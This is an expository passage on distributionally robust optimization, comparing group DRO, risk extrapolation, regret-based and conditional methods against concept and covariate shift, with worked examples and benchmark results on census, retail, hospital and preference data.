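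Groups can also be poorly suited to group DRO without anyone designing them that way. Zhou and colleagues classified tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, in a dataset where some dialects of English correlate with the toxic labels. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 56.0% when the 16 groups combined dialect and label, but 35.2% when the groups were the four dialects alone, about the same as ERM's 34.3%. Grouping the tweets automatically by similarity of meaning did not help group DRO either (32.8%). Group-conditional DRO reached 48.4% with the dialect groups and 45.1% with the automatic ones, although both results varied by six or seven points between runs.

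### Coloured digits

The only group label available is often the source of the data, such as the hospital or the year. The developer can then treat each training domain as a group, but a new domain may not be a mixture of the old ones. Arjovsky and colleagues constructed a simple example of such a domain.

The task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is in 0–4 or 5–9. A random 25% of the labels are reversed, so a model that reads the digit perfectly is right 75% of the time. Each image is coloured red or green. The colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) treats an image as just two signals, its shape and its colour. The table gives the accuracy of a rule that uses only one of them.

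| Rule | 90% domain | 80% domain | Worst training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 90% | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Group DRO selects colour because colour is 80% accurate in its worst training domain, against 75% for shape. Combining the two signals cannot do better, because colour is more reliable in both training domains whenever they disagree, so the most accurate rule always follows colour. ERM also selects colour, and both methods then fail in the test domain.

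The certificate is correct for every mixture of the two training domains, but in such a mixture the colour matches the label between 80% and 90% of the time. The test domain can still be written as a weighted sum of the training domains if one weight is negative:

$$P_{\text{test}} = 8\,P_{80} - 7\,P_{90}$$

The weights 8 and −7 add up to 1, and 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. Since the domains differ only in how often colour matches the label, the same weights combine the two full training distributions into the test distribution. The test domain therefore lies on the straight line through the two training domains, but far outside the segment between them.

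Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that the group DRO solution is also a stationary point of a weighted sum of the training risks, with nonnegative weights. In the coloured digits example, colour still predicts the label at least 80% of the time under any such weighting.

Neural networks behave much as the two-signal version predicts. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020), group DRO's accuracy fell from 88.9% in training to 22.3% in the test, and ERM's fell from 87.4% to 17.1%. In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the accuracy of robust training over the domains fell from 84.3% to 15.2%.

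The developer can solve this problem by pooling the training data and dividing it into four groups by label and colour. The colour rule is always wrong in the two groups where colour and label don't match, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%, while the shape rule is right about 75% of the time in all four. Group DRO therefore selects the shape rule. The test domain contains the same four groups in different proportions, so it falls inside the new uncertainty set. Jo and colleagues used these groups in their unshifted test, where group DRO reached 73.1% on the worst group, close to the maximum of 75%. But the developer has to know beforehand to group by colour.

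### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues look for a remedy that needs only domain labels. They assume that the target will differ from the training domains in the same ways as those domains differ from each other, but perhaps by more. Their method, risk extrapolation, therefore allows negative weights down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$\max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\; \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}} \sum_{e=1}^m \lambda_e R_e \;=\; (1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R_e + \lambda_{\min} \sum_{e=1}^m R_e$$

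Here $R_e$ is the risk in training domain $e$ and $m$ is the number of domains. Setting $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ gives group DRO. With two domains, the largest possible weight is $w = 1 - \lambda_{\min}$, and the other domain then has weight $1 - w$.

The colour rule has an error of 20% in the 80% domain and 10% in the 90% domain. Its extrapolated risk is

$$0.20\,w + 0.10\,(1-w) = 0.10 + 0.10\,w$$

The shape rule has 25% error in both domains, so its extrapolated risk is 0.25 for every w. It has the lower extrapolated risk when 0.10 + 0.10w exceeds 0.25, which means w is above 1.5, or equivalently $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −0.5.

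The test domain requires w = 8, where the formula gives the colour rule's true test error of 90%. Risk extrapolation already selects the right rule at w = 2, but the certificate does not cover the test domain, which is still outside the set.

Some of the weighted sums are not probability distributions, so they don't describe populations that could exist. With w = 3, the set includes 3 times the 90% domain minus 2 times the 80% domain, where the colour would match the label 110% of the time and fail to match it −10% of the time. The maximum over the risks is still well defined.

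The formula can also be written as the worst training risk plus $-\lambda_{\min}$ times the sum of the gaps between that risk and each other domain's risk. Risk extrapolation therefore penalizes unequal risks, and it can favour a model that is worse in every training domain, such as the shape rule. In practice, Krueger and colleagues prefer a variant that adds a penalty on the variance of the risks, because it is simpler and trains more stably.

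Whether equal risks are desirable depends on why the risks differ. Suppose two hospitals have data of different quality, so the best available model errs on 10% of patients in one and 30% in the other. A poor model errs on 35% in both. With w = 1.5, the extrapolated risk is 1.5 × 30% − 0.5 × 10% = 40% for the best model and 35% for the poor model, so the method selects the poor model. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that risk extrapolation does not distinguish between a model that fits a domain badly and a domain that is inherently noisy.

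On the coloured digits, risk extrapolation reached a test accuracy of 66.1%, and the variance version reached 68.7%. A network given the digits without colour reached 73.0%. Some of these results came from settings tuned on the test domain, which a developer could not do in practice. Tuning on the training domains instead would not work here, because the colour rule is more accurate than the shape rule in both of them, so validation would favour a w too small to reject the colour rule. When Krueger and colleagues chose settings using only the training domains, on another version of the coloured digits and three further image datasets, the variance version stayed within one percentage point of ERM.

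### How hard extrapolation is

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, examine what negative weights change in theory. They begin with a one-shot game in which the developer picks a model and the adversary then picks the weights. Negative weights give the adversary a larger set to choose from, but only finitely many choices matter, because its best choice gives every domain but one the minimum weight and the remaining domain the rest. With two training domains and w = 1.5, it needs to consider only the weights 1.5 and −0.5, in either order. The one-shot game therefore doesn't reflect the common intuition that extrapolation is much harder than interpolation.

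Rosenfeld and colleagues replace it with a repeated game. In each round t, the developer chooses parameters $\theta_t$, the adversary chooses weights, and the developer incurs the resulting weighted risk $f_t(\theta_t)$. The measure of success after T rounds is the regret,

$$\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta_t) - \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta)$$

which compares the developer's total loss with that of the best single model in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average disadvantage per round tends to zero.

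The analysis assumes that the possible parameters form a convex set and that each domain's risk is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The result on mixtures also requires an upper limit on the curvature. Linear regression can satisfy these conditions, but the risk of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters. The analysis also assumes that the developer knows the risks exactly, so there is no sampling error.

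If the adversary can use only mixtures, regret grows at least in proportion to log T, unless a single model is optimal for every domain. ERM on all the domains seen so far achieves this rate, so it is minimax-optimal in the sense that no other method's regret grows more slowly against the worst sequence of domains.

Negative weights can make a combination of convex risks non-convex. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and its risk is θ² in one domain and 3θ² in another. Both risks have their minimum at θ = 0. Weighting the first by 2 and the second by −1 gives −θ², which has its maximum there. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a case in which an adversary sees the developer's model before choosing the weights, and regret grows in proportion to T whatever method the developer uses.

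A weaker adversary must fix its whole sequence before the game begins. Keeping regret below a constant multiple of T is then possible in principle but NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless a large class of hard problems also has efficient solutions. Regret grows at least in proportion to √T. A noisy version of ERM, which adds a random linear term to the total risk before minimizing it, matches this rate if the developer can solve the non-convex minimization. After 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9 and √T is 100, so, leaving constants aside, the statistical gap between mixtures and extrapolation is modest compared with the computational one.

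ERM can still fail on the coloured digits, even though it is optimal in this game. Suppose a developer has trained on the 90% and 80% domains and then meets the test domain repeatedly, retraining each time on all the domains so far. Error rates are not convex, but they illustrate what the game rewards. At the first encounter, ERM uses colour and is right 10% of the time. Once that domain joins the training data, colour matches the label 60% of the time on average, and ERM switches to shape. After nine encounters the average is below 24%, so ERM uses colour again, but with its meaning reversed, and is right 90% of the time from then on. Because regret is measured over all rounds, the first failure matters less as the rounds accumulate. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore offer the repeated game as a supplement to the one-shot game, which remains better suited to applications where a single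 mistake is very harmful.

### Domains that no weighting reaches

Negative weights extend the set only along directions in which the training domains already differ. Krueger and colleagues point out that a mixture set has at most one direction of variation per domain, however many variables the data contain. Because the weights must add up to 1, two domains define a line and three at most a plane. An image has thousands of pixels, so a handful of domains covers very few of the ways a new one could differ.

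Whatever the training domains have in common stays the same under every weighting. The shape of a coloured digit predicts its label 75% of the time in both training domains, and 8 × 75% − 7 × 75% is still 75%. A new domain with messier handwriting, where shape is right only 60% of the time, therefore lies off the line. A domain with blue digits also lies off the line, because blue has probability zero in both training domains and any weighted sum of zeros is zero. If every hospital in the training data uses the same make of slide scanner, no weighting of their slides produces images from another make.

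## Changes in the relation between inputs and labels

In September 2013, a large US online retailer built a model to predict which new customers would buy nothing more within a year. The training data covered customers who made their first purchase between January and September 2012. In October 2012, the company launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion. Its discounts had never exceeded 20% before. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random customer who leaves than to a random one who stays. A neural network scored 0.729 on customers from before the promotion and 0.676 on later ones.

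The promotion brought in different customers, which is a covariate shift. There was also a concept shift, because larger discounts offered by email were associated with a higher risk of leaving among the earlier customers but a lower risk among the later ones.

A developer can detect a covariate shift as soon as inputs from the target arrive, and can often correct for it by reweighting the source data. Detecting a concept shift, which is a change in the label rule P(Y|X), requires labels from the target, and in this case those took a year to arrive. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* that the worst-case approach is often unnecessary for covariate shifts and more useful for concept shifts. But the source data do not show in which direction the label rule will change, or by how much.

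### One input and two opposed rules

Suppose that 90% of the source customers with a certain record leave, so the label is 1 with probability 0.9. The model predicts a probability q, and its loss is the squared difference between q and the label. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Suppose a label is 1 with probability p and a model predicts q. The expected squared loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), and no prediction can remove the second term, which comes from the randomness of the label. If p is 0.9 in training, ERM predicts 0.9. Now let the ambiguity set contain every p from 0.9 − g to 0.9. As long as q is above 0.5, the lowest p gives the highest loss, so the robust prediction is 0.9 − g until it reaches 0.5. It then stays at 0.5 however large g becomes, because the loss there is 0.25 for either label, while any lower prediction would have a loss above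 0.25 at p = 0.9.

The table compares three predictions when the rule stays the same and when p falls to 0.2.

| Prediction | Loss if p stays at 0.9 | Loss if p falls to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (ERM) | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 (DRO with g of 0.4 or more) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 (best after the reversal) | 0.58 | 0.16 |

A set that contains the reversal needs g = 0.7, so DRO predicts 0.5, which gives no information about whether the customer will leave. This prediction limits the loss if the reversal happens, but nearly triples the loss if it doesn't.

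A smaller set can also help. With g = 0.2, DRO predicts 0.7, and its loss after the reversal is 0.41, compared with 0.65 for ERM, even though p = 0.2 is far outside the set. DRO does better here only because the set includes lower values of p and p did fall. If p had risen to 1, the loss would have been 0.09 for DRO and 0.01 for ERM.

No training method can find a single prediction q that is best under both rules, because the best prediction is 0.9 under one and 0.2 under the other. These values are 0.7 apart, so q is at least 0.35 away from one of them. Under that rule, the loss is at least 0.35², or about 0.12, above the lowest possible. A model can do better only if its inputs indicate which rule applies.

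### Regret instead of loss

DRO predicts 0.5 partly because it judges every distribution by its total loss, including the part that no model could avoid. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, subtract this part and minimize the worst-case regret:

$$\min_\theta \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} \Big\{ R_Q(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} R_Q(\theta') \Big\}$$

In the example, the regret is (q − p)². It is largest at one end of the set, so the prediction that minimizes the worst-case regret is the midpoint, 0.9 − g/2. With g = 0.4 this is 0.7, while DRO already predicts 0.5. With g = 0.7 it is 0.55, which is hardly more informative than 0.5. The loss at 0.55 is 0.21 if the rule stays the same and 0.28 if it reverses, so the worst-case loss is higher than DRO's 0.25.

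*Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes the same trade-off for controllers. Performance is more balanced across the set, but the worst-case loss may be larger. The paper measures regret against a controller that is given every disturbance in advance. In the example, the equivalent would be a model that is given each customer's label. Such a model has no loss, so regret would equal loss and the prediction would again be 0.5.

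The midpoint differs from ERM's prediction only because the set in the example is one-sided. If p could lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1, minimizing regret would give 0.9, the same as ERM, while DRO would give 0.8. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove more generally that ERM's solution minimizes the worst-case regret at every radius when the loss is strictly convex and quadratic and the Wasserstein distance averages squared or higher powers of the movements.

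With other losses, minimizing regret can lead to different decisions. In one example, newspapers cost 0.1 each and sell for 2, and demand is normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. ERM orders about 117 newspapers and DRO with a radius of 10 orders about 112, even though an unsold newspaper costs far less than a missed sale. ERM's order earns more than DRO's under most of the normal distributions in the ball, and by a larger margin than when it earns less. With such prices, minimizing regret can justify ordering more as the ball grows. However, evaluating the worst-case regret is NP-hard even for some simple piecewise linear losses that ordinary DRO handles efficiently.

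### Bounded changes in the average outcome

Another way to protect against concept shift is to limit how far the label rule can move at each input. Kido (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, considers a state deciding who should join an employment programme, using a randomized trial from another state. The state knows its own residents' characteristics but not how they would respond to the programme.

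Kido's ambiguity set uses the target's distribution of inputs. For each kind of person, it contains every distribution of outcomes within a Wasserstein distance δ of the one in the trial. The average outcome of any treatment can then change by at most δ, so the state can think of the radius δ as a limit on that change. Ideally, δ would equal the true distance between the two states' outcome distributions, but computing that distance would require the missing outcome data from the target.

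Kido proves that the worst-case average outcome is the source average minus δ, or the lowest possible outcome if that is higher. Suppose people with a certain record earn $20,000 a year on average with the programme and $18,000 without it, and δ is $5,000. The worst cases are $15,000 and $13,000, so the robust rule still assigns these people to the programme. The set contains a state where they would earn $15,000 with the programme and $18,000 without it, but the adversary lowers earnings under whichever treatment the rule chooses, so the ranking stays the same. Minimizing regret would also select the programme, whose worst-case regret is $3,000, compared with $7,000 for leaving people out.

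The rule that assumes the trial's averages hold in the new state is therefore already robust in Kido's sense, provided the state can choose freely for each kind of person or the lowest outcome never matters. The developer gains a guarantee of robustness but makes the same decisions as before, as with Hu and colleagues' result for reweighting.

The robust rule and the simple one can differ when neither condition holds. Suppose the state must treat everyone alike, and the population has two groups of equal size. The first earns $4,000 with the programme and $1,000 without it, and the second earns $20,000 with it and $22,000 without it. The programme has the higher overall average, $12,000 against $11,500. In the worst case, each group's earnings fall by $5,000, but not below zero, so the first group earns nothing either way. The averages become $7,500 with the programme and $8,500 without it,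 so the robust rule cancels a programme that benefits the poorer group. On data from welfare-to-work experiments of the early 1980s, however, Kido found that the robust rule achieved better average outcomes in the target population than the simple one.

Wang and colleagues use KL divergence to limit how much the label rule can change at each input, and compare this with limiting the divergence of inputs and labels together. A joint limit lets the adversary change the distribution of inputs, or concentrate all the allowed change on the few inputs where a changed label rule does the most harm. If the developer knows that only the label rule will change, and by a limited amount everywhere, much of this protection is unnecessary.

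In a simulation with three possible actions, 19,500 training examples and a budget of 0.1, the worst-case reward over the new set, which their method maximizes, was 0.168 for their method and 0.062 for the joint method. When they instead drew random shifts at a divergence of exactly 0.1, the gap was much smaller, with a lowest reward of 0.217 for their method and 0.202 for the joint method. All of these shifts belonged to the set, so the test does not show what happens when the budget is wrong.

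The budgets in these tests were also small compared with what a reversal would need. A KL budget of 0.1 lets a probability of 0.9 fall to about 0.74, and the largest budget tested, 0.2, lets it fall to about 0.67. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 would need a budget of 1.36.

### Mixtures of label rules

If the developer has labelled data from several sources, their differences can suggest how the label rule might change. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, use the set

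$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{ Q :\; Q(X) = Q^\star(X),\;\; Q(Y\mid X) = \sum_{l} \gamma_l\, P_l(Y\mid X) \Big\}$$

where $P_l$ is the distribution of source l and the weights $\gamma_l$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The inputs come from unlabelled target data, and only the label rule is uncertain. If all the sources have the same inputs as the target, this is the same set as in ordinary group DRO.

The certificate holds if the target's label rule is a mixture of the source rules with the same weights at every input. A state that follows West Virginia's rule for young people and Maryland's for older people is generally outside the set, even though each part of its rule occurs in the training data. The developer cannot check this assumption without target labels.

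In the worked example, suppose everyone in the target has the same record, and the sources have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The robust prediction is 0.7, and a target with a probability of 0.2 is outside the set. Adding a source with a probability of 0.2 brings this target into the set but changes the robust prediction to 0.5. With more varied inputs, the model can instead rely on features that predict the label similarly in all the sources, which is what Guo and colleagues intend.

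Guo and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from two sources, varying the first source's share of the data from 10% to 90%. Conditional group DRO had a lower worst-case risk than group DRO and ERM at every share. As in the test by Wang and colleagues, the worst case was taken over the new method's own uncertainty set. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of knowing the target's inputs when the mixture assumption is true.

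*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also uses unlabelled target inputs but needs only one labelled source. It ties the ambiguity set to two reference distributions. One is the source, and the other combines the target's inputs with the source's label rule, which stands in for the target's unknown rule.

Sometimes the developer knows why the relation between inputs and labels might change. *Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates* (2026) covers the case where a variable is recorded in the source data but not in the target data. Suppose West Virginia, the source, records who is a student and Maryland, the target, doesn't. In both states, among people whose records are otherwise identical, 90% of non-students and 20% of students have a job. If students make up a share s of these people,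 their overall employment rate is 90% − 70% × s. A developer who expects s to be at most 30% in Maryland can limit the uncertainty set to rates between 69% and 90%. The paper applies its method to cardiac arrest data from different countries.

This set is much narrower than one that allows any change in the label rule, because it assumes that the employment rate among students is the same in both states, as is the rate among non-students. The developer cannot check this assumption in Maryland, where nobody recorded who was a student.

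### Separate budgets for inputs and labels

Duan and colleagues designed a set for cases like the retailer's, where the inputs and the label rule change together. It has separate budgets for covariate shift and concept shift. During training, the adversary alters the inputs of existing examples but keeps their labels. The covariate budget limits how far the altered examples move, measured by the features the network computes.

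One method limits concept shift by using a second model trained on a different domain. The adversary searches for altered examples that the current model gets wrong but the second model gets right. The two domains' label rules are likely to disagree on these examples, so the uncertainty set covers changes in the rule that resemble the differences between the training domains.

They tested this on the retailer's data and on predicting deaths in intensive care, where they trained on hospitals in three US regions and tested on a fourth. The table gives the average AUROC. Adversarial data augmentation alters the inputs similarly but has no second model.

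| Method | Customers leaving | Deaths in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.659 | 0.852 |
| Group DRO | 0.670 | 0.868 |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 0.667 | 0.883 |
| Separate budgets | 0.689 | 0.914 |

Separate budgets did best in every test period and every region. Their gain over ERM was 0.062 for the hospitals, where Duan and colleagues expect mostly covariate shift, but only 0.030 for the retailer, whose data had the stronger concept shift. On the retailer's data, even the best method stayed well below the 0.729 measured before the promotion.

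The way they define the concept budget may explain part of this. All the training customers joined before the promotion, so the differences between training domains gave little reason to expect the effect of email discounts to reverse. Duan and colleagues choose the strength of both budgets by holding out one training domain at a time, which has the same limitation. They acknowledge that the model may deteriorate much as ERM does if the real shift exceeds the range suggested by the training domains.

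### Preferences that change

Developers often train language models on human preferences. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to favour the chosen response. Another annotator might have picked the other response, and a different population of users might do so more often. Such a change in preferences is a concept shift because the prompt and responses stay the same.

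*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) builds a three-level set that extends the hierarchical set of Jo and colleagues. The adversary can change group proportions, slightly move the numerical representation of each prompt, and reverse a fraction ρ of the preferences for each prompt and pair of responses.

Write M for the margin, which measures how much more the trained model favours the chosen response than a fixed reference model does. The ordinary DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−M)), and reversing the preference increases it by exactly M. The worst-case loss for this level of the set is therefore

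$$\log(1+e^{-M}) + \rho \max(M, 0)$$

Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by increasing the margin. If the set allows a fraction ρ of the preferences to reverse, the best margin is log((1 − ρ)/ρ) for ρ between 0 and 1/2, and zero for ρ of 1/2 or more. The worked example has the same solution if its starting probability is 1 instead of 0.9. In DPO, a margin M corresponds to a predicted probability of 1/(1 + e^(−M)) that an annotator would choose the same response. At the best margin, this probability is 1 − ρ for ρ up to 1/2, and 0.5 for any larger ρ. A set that allows half of the preferences to reverse therefore produces a model with no learned preference between the two responses.

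The fraction ρ is the same for all prompts in a group. A pair that all annotators would agree on gets the same margin limit as one they would disagree on, because the training data contain only one judgement of each pair.

Jian and Yang tested the method on continuations of short texts, using automatic scores for anger and fear instead of human annotators. In training, the preferred continuation was the one with the higher combined score, weighted 0.2 on anger and 0.8 on fear. They swapped the weights to create the preference shift. The table shows how often a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, favoured the preferred continuation after the shift.

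| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| Preference level only | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Prompt level only | 85.0% | 83.0% |
| All three levels | 85.4% | 82.3% |

The component designed for changed preferences raised average accuracy by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. The component designed for changed prompts raised it by about 2 points. On a second model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, using all three levels together raised average accuracy from 86.9% to 88.3% but did not improve worst-group accuracy.

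The old and new criteria must also have agreed on most of the pairs, because ordinary DPO was still right on 83% of them after the shift, compared with 87% before. Jian and Yang chose the radii by accuracy on unshifted data. They found that moderate values of ρ improved robustness but large ones could reduce accuracy.

The same component can also protect against wrong labels in the training data. Jian and Yang reversed 10% to 40% of the training preferences and tested on correct ones. When they reversed the clearest preferences, their method did better than the alternatives at the higher reversal rates. A method designed for random errors did best when they reversed preferences at random.

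### A few labels from the target

All of these sets rely on an assumption about the target's label rule because the rule is unknown. A few labelled examples from the target can provide some information about it. In the worked example, suppose that after the reversal the developer obtains n labels for customers with this record and uses the share who left as the prediction. The expected loss is then 0.16 + 0.16/n. With 32 labels this is 0.165, and with two it is 0.24, slightly below DRO's 0.25.

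Real data contain many different inputs, so a small sample includes few or no examples of each. Such a sample helps only if the model can apply what it learns from one input to others. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to make this easier in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* by writing each census record as text and using a language model to convert the text into numerical features. They trained a small neural network on these features with 20,000 examples from one US state, then continued training on 32 labelled examples from another. They repeated this for 2,550 pairs of states on each of three tasks.

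For predicting who has public health insurance, the 32 target examples raised macro F1, which weights both classes equally, by 1.2 points on average. Among the 500 pairs with the strongest concept shifts, the gain was 5.4 points, which put the network 2.2 points ahead of boosted decision trees, a strong standard method for tabular data. Without the target examples, the language model's features made the network worse on this task.

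Zeng and colleagues used 64 target labels in total, 32 for further training on the target and 32 to choose the training settings. They also tried using all 64 to choose the settings, without the further training. Splitting the labels was clearly better for predicting health insurance and whether people had moved house, but only marginally better for predicting income.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) calculates how many labels a related task requires. A classifier returns a set of possible labels, and the developer wants these sets to be reliable for every class separately. If the shift can take any form, source labels and unlabelled target inputs do not provide the necessary information, however many there are, but a labelled sample from the target does. With K classes and a tolerance of ε, the number of labels needed per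 class grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\log K}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Halving the tolerance requires four times as many labels. Going from 10 classes to 100 doubles the number of labels needed per class, so the total increases by a factor of 20.

Target labels may not exist when the developer needs them. The retailer had to wait a year to learn whether a customer had left, so its first predictions after the promotion relied on older data. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers redesigned the model and began updating it continually.

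## How far the mismatch explains uneven results

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.7% to 86.0%, but on the coloured digits it failed almost as badly as ERM. One hypothesis is that such results depend on whether the ambiguity set matches the real shift. If so, robust training should outperform ERM when the target distribution lies inside the set and have no reliable advantage when it lies outside.

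Frequent failures on shifts inside the uncertainty set, or frequent successes on shifts outside it, would count against this hypothesis. The hypothesis would also explain little if results depended mainly on other factors, such as model type or tuning.

Theory only partly supports the hypothesis, because a certificate bounds the robust model's risk but does not guarantee that ERM does worse. In the test by Hu and colleagues, the changed class proportions were inside the uncertainty set, yet DRO with free weights had the same error rate as ERM on the adult census data.

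A direct test of this explanation would check whether each target distribution lies in the uncertainty set. The large benchmarks instead measure how much of the lost accuracy comes from a change in the inputs and how much from a change in how labels depend on them, which is easier to do.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Cai and colleagues go from the source to the target in steps, changing either the inputs or the label rule at each step. They can compare label rules only for inputs that occur in both the source and the target. The following invented example adds 70-year-olds to the earlier toy population.

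| Age | Share of source | Share of target | Share of shared population | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 70 | 0% | 30% | 0% | undefined | 40% |

The model's overall error is 18% in the source and 30% in the target, so accuracy drops by 12 percentage points.

The shared population is a fictitious one that contains the inputs common to both places. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x in the source and the target, its share in the shared population is proportional to

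$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

This is 0.2 for ages 30 and 40 and zero for age 70, so half the shared population is 30 years old and the other half is 40.

Write $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ for the model's expected loss at input x under the source's and the target's label rule, and S for the shared population. The drop is then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

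The first bracket changes the ages from the source mix to the shared mix under the source's label rule, which raises the error from 18% to 20%. The middle term changes only the label rule, raising the error to 25%. The last bracket changes the ages from the shared mix to the target mix under the target's label rule, raising the error to 30%. Of the 12-point increase, 2 points come from familiar but difficult inputs becoming more common, 5 from concept shift, and 5 from inputs that are rarer in the source or absent from it.

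Nobody knows p(x) and q(x) for real census records, so the developer trains a second classifier to predict whether a record comes from the source or the target. If the training data contain equal numbers of both, the classifier's probability for "target" estimates q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Weighting the source examples by this probability, and the target examples by the probability for "source", makes both samples resemble the shared population. The method needs labelled target examples, but only enough to evaluate a model.

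Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary. The concept shift term also depends on the model, and it is negative if P(Y|X) changes in a way that happens to favour the model's predictions.

An ambiguity set may contain only some distribution shifts. A reweighting set can make 40-year-olds more common but cannot add 70-year-olds if the training data has none. A set that fixes P(Y|X) excludes any change in how outcomes depend on features among 30-year-olds.

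Cai and colleagues checked the method on shifts whose cause they knew. In the West Virginia and Maryland example, they deliberately left education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so the omission created a concept shift. The method attributed a substantial part of the drop in accuracy to this concept shift, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

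They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. The method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to unfamiliar inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, familiar inputs accounted for more of the drop, and reweighting the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Unlike DRO, this reweighting targeted a known population.

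### Concept shift in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, used this kind of analysis to find which shifts dominate in tabular data such as census records. The November 2024 version tests 60,000 combinations of a method and its settings on natural shifts in 5 datasets. Concept shifts were the most common, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The model class and tuning mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

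The 2023 conference version, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, reports on 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Concept shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs and over 60% of it in 70.2%. The introduction also describes 80% of the pairs as "primarily" affected by concept shift, but gives no threshold for "primarily". The 87.2% figure is the easiest to interpret. None of the three figures applies to pairs with small drops.

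The data also come only from economics and traffic, where missing variables are common. A photograph usually contains most of the information needed to label it, so Liu and colleagues expect strong concept shifts to be rarer in images. *WILDS* and most other well-known tests of robustness use images or text, and *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that researchers had paid little attention to shifts in tabular data.

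In some popular tabular tests, no robust method could gain much. Liu and colleagues measured relative regret, the percentage by which the source model's error on the target exceeds the lowest error attainable there. If the source model errs on 22% of the target and the best available model on 20%, relative regret is 10%. It was small when they trained on the largest demographic group in a dataset and tested on the smallest, for instance training on white men and testing on non-white women in the Adult data. The source model was already close to the best one for the target, so DRO's failure to improve on it in such a test is weak evidence about DRO's ambiguity set.

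### A missing language variable

In one case, a model was trained on 20,000 Californian census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower in Puerto Rico than in California, and the decomposition attributed 89% of the drop to concept shift.

To locate the change, Liu and colleagues fitted one model to each place, weighting both datasets to resemble the shared population. They then used a small decision tree to find the kinds of people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. These were mainly college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

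Such jobs require a lot of communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. The researchers therefore added each person's English proficiency from the census database. The drop shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, while accuracy in California barely changed. People with otherwise identical records apparently had much more similar earnings in the two places when their English proficiency was also the same.

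Adding the new variable helped all kinds of methods, including ordinary ones, so the improvement did not depend on an ambiguity set. The variable made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota, which suggests that a variable that explains one shift may be irrelevant to another. The researchers also needed data from Puerto Rico to find the new variable.

### Worst-case distributions and real states

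The worst distribution in an ambiguity set may look nothing like a real target. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a 2024 talk on joint work with Liu and others, Namkoong shows that the worst-case distribution DRO constructed from Californian data did not match the distributions of the US states used as real targets.

To predict who has public health insurance, the researchers also trained boosted trees on the worst-case distribution from KL-based DRO. Performance improved in the worst of 50 target states but fell a lot across the states overall. *Language for Distribution Shifts* (2025), a lecture on the same research, describes the worst case for chi-square DRO on income prediction as too conservative.

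A set can therefore fit badly even if it includes the real target. Training may then prepare the model for a much worse population that will never occur in practice, as with the large Wasserstein balls described earlier.

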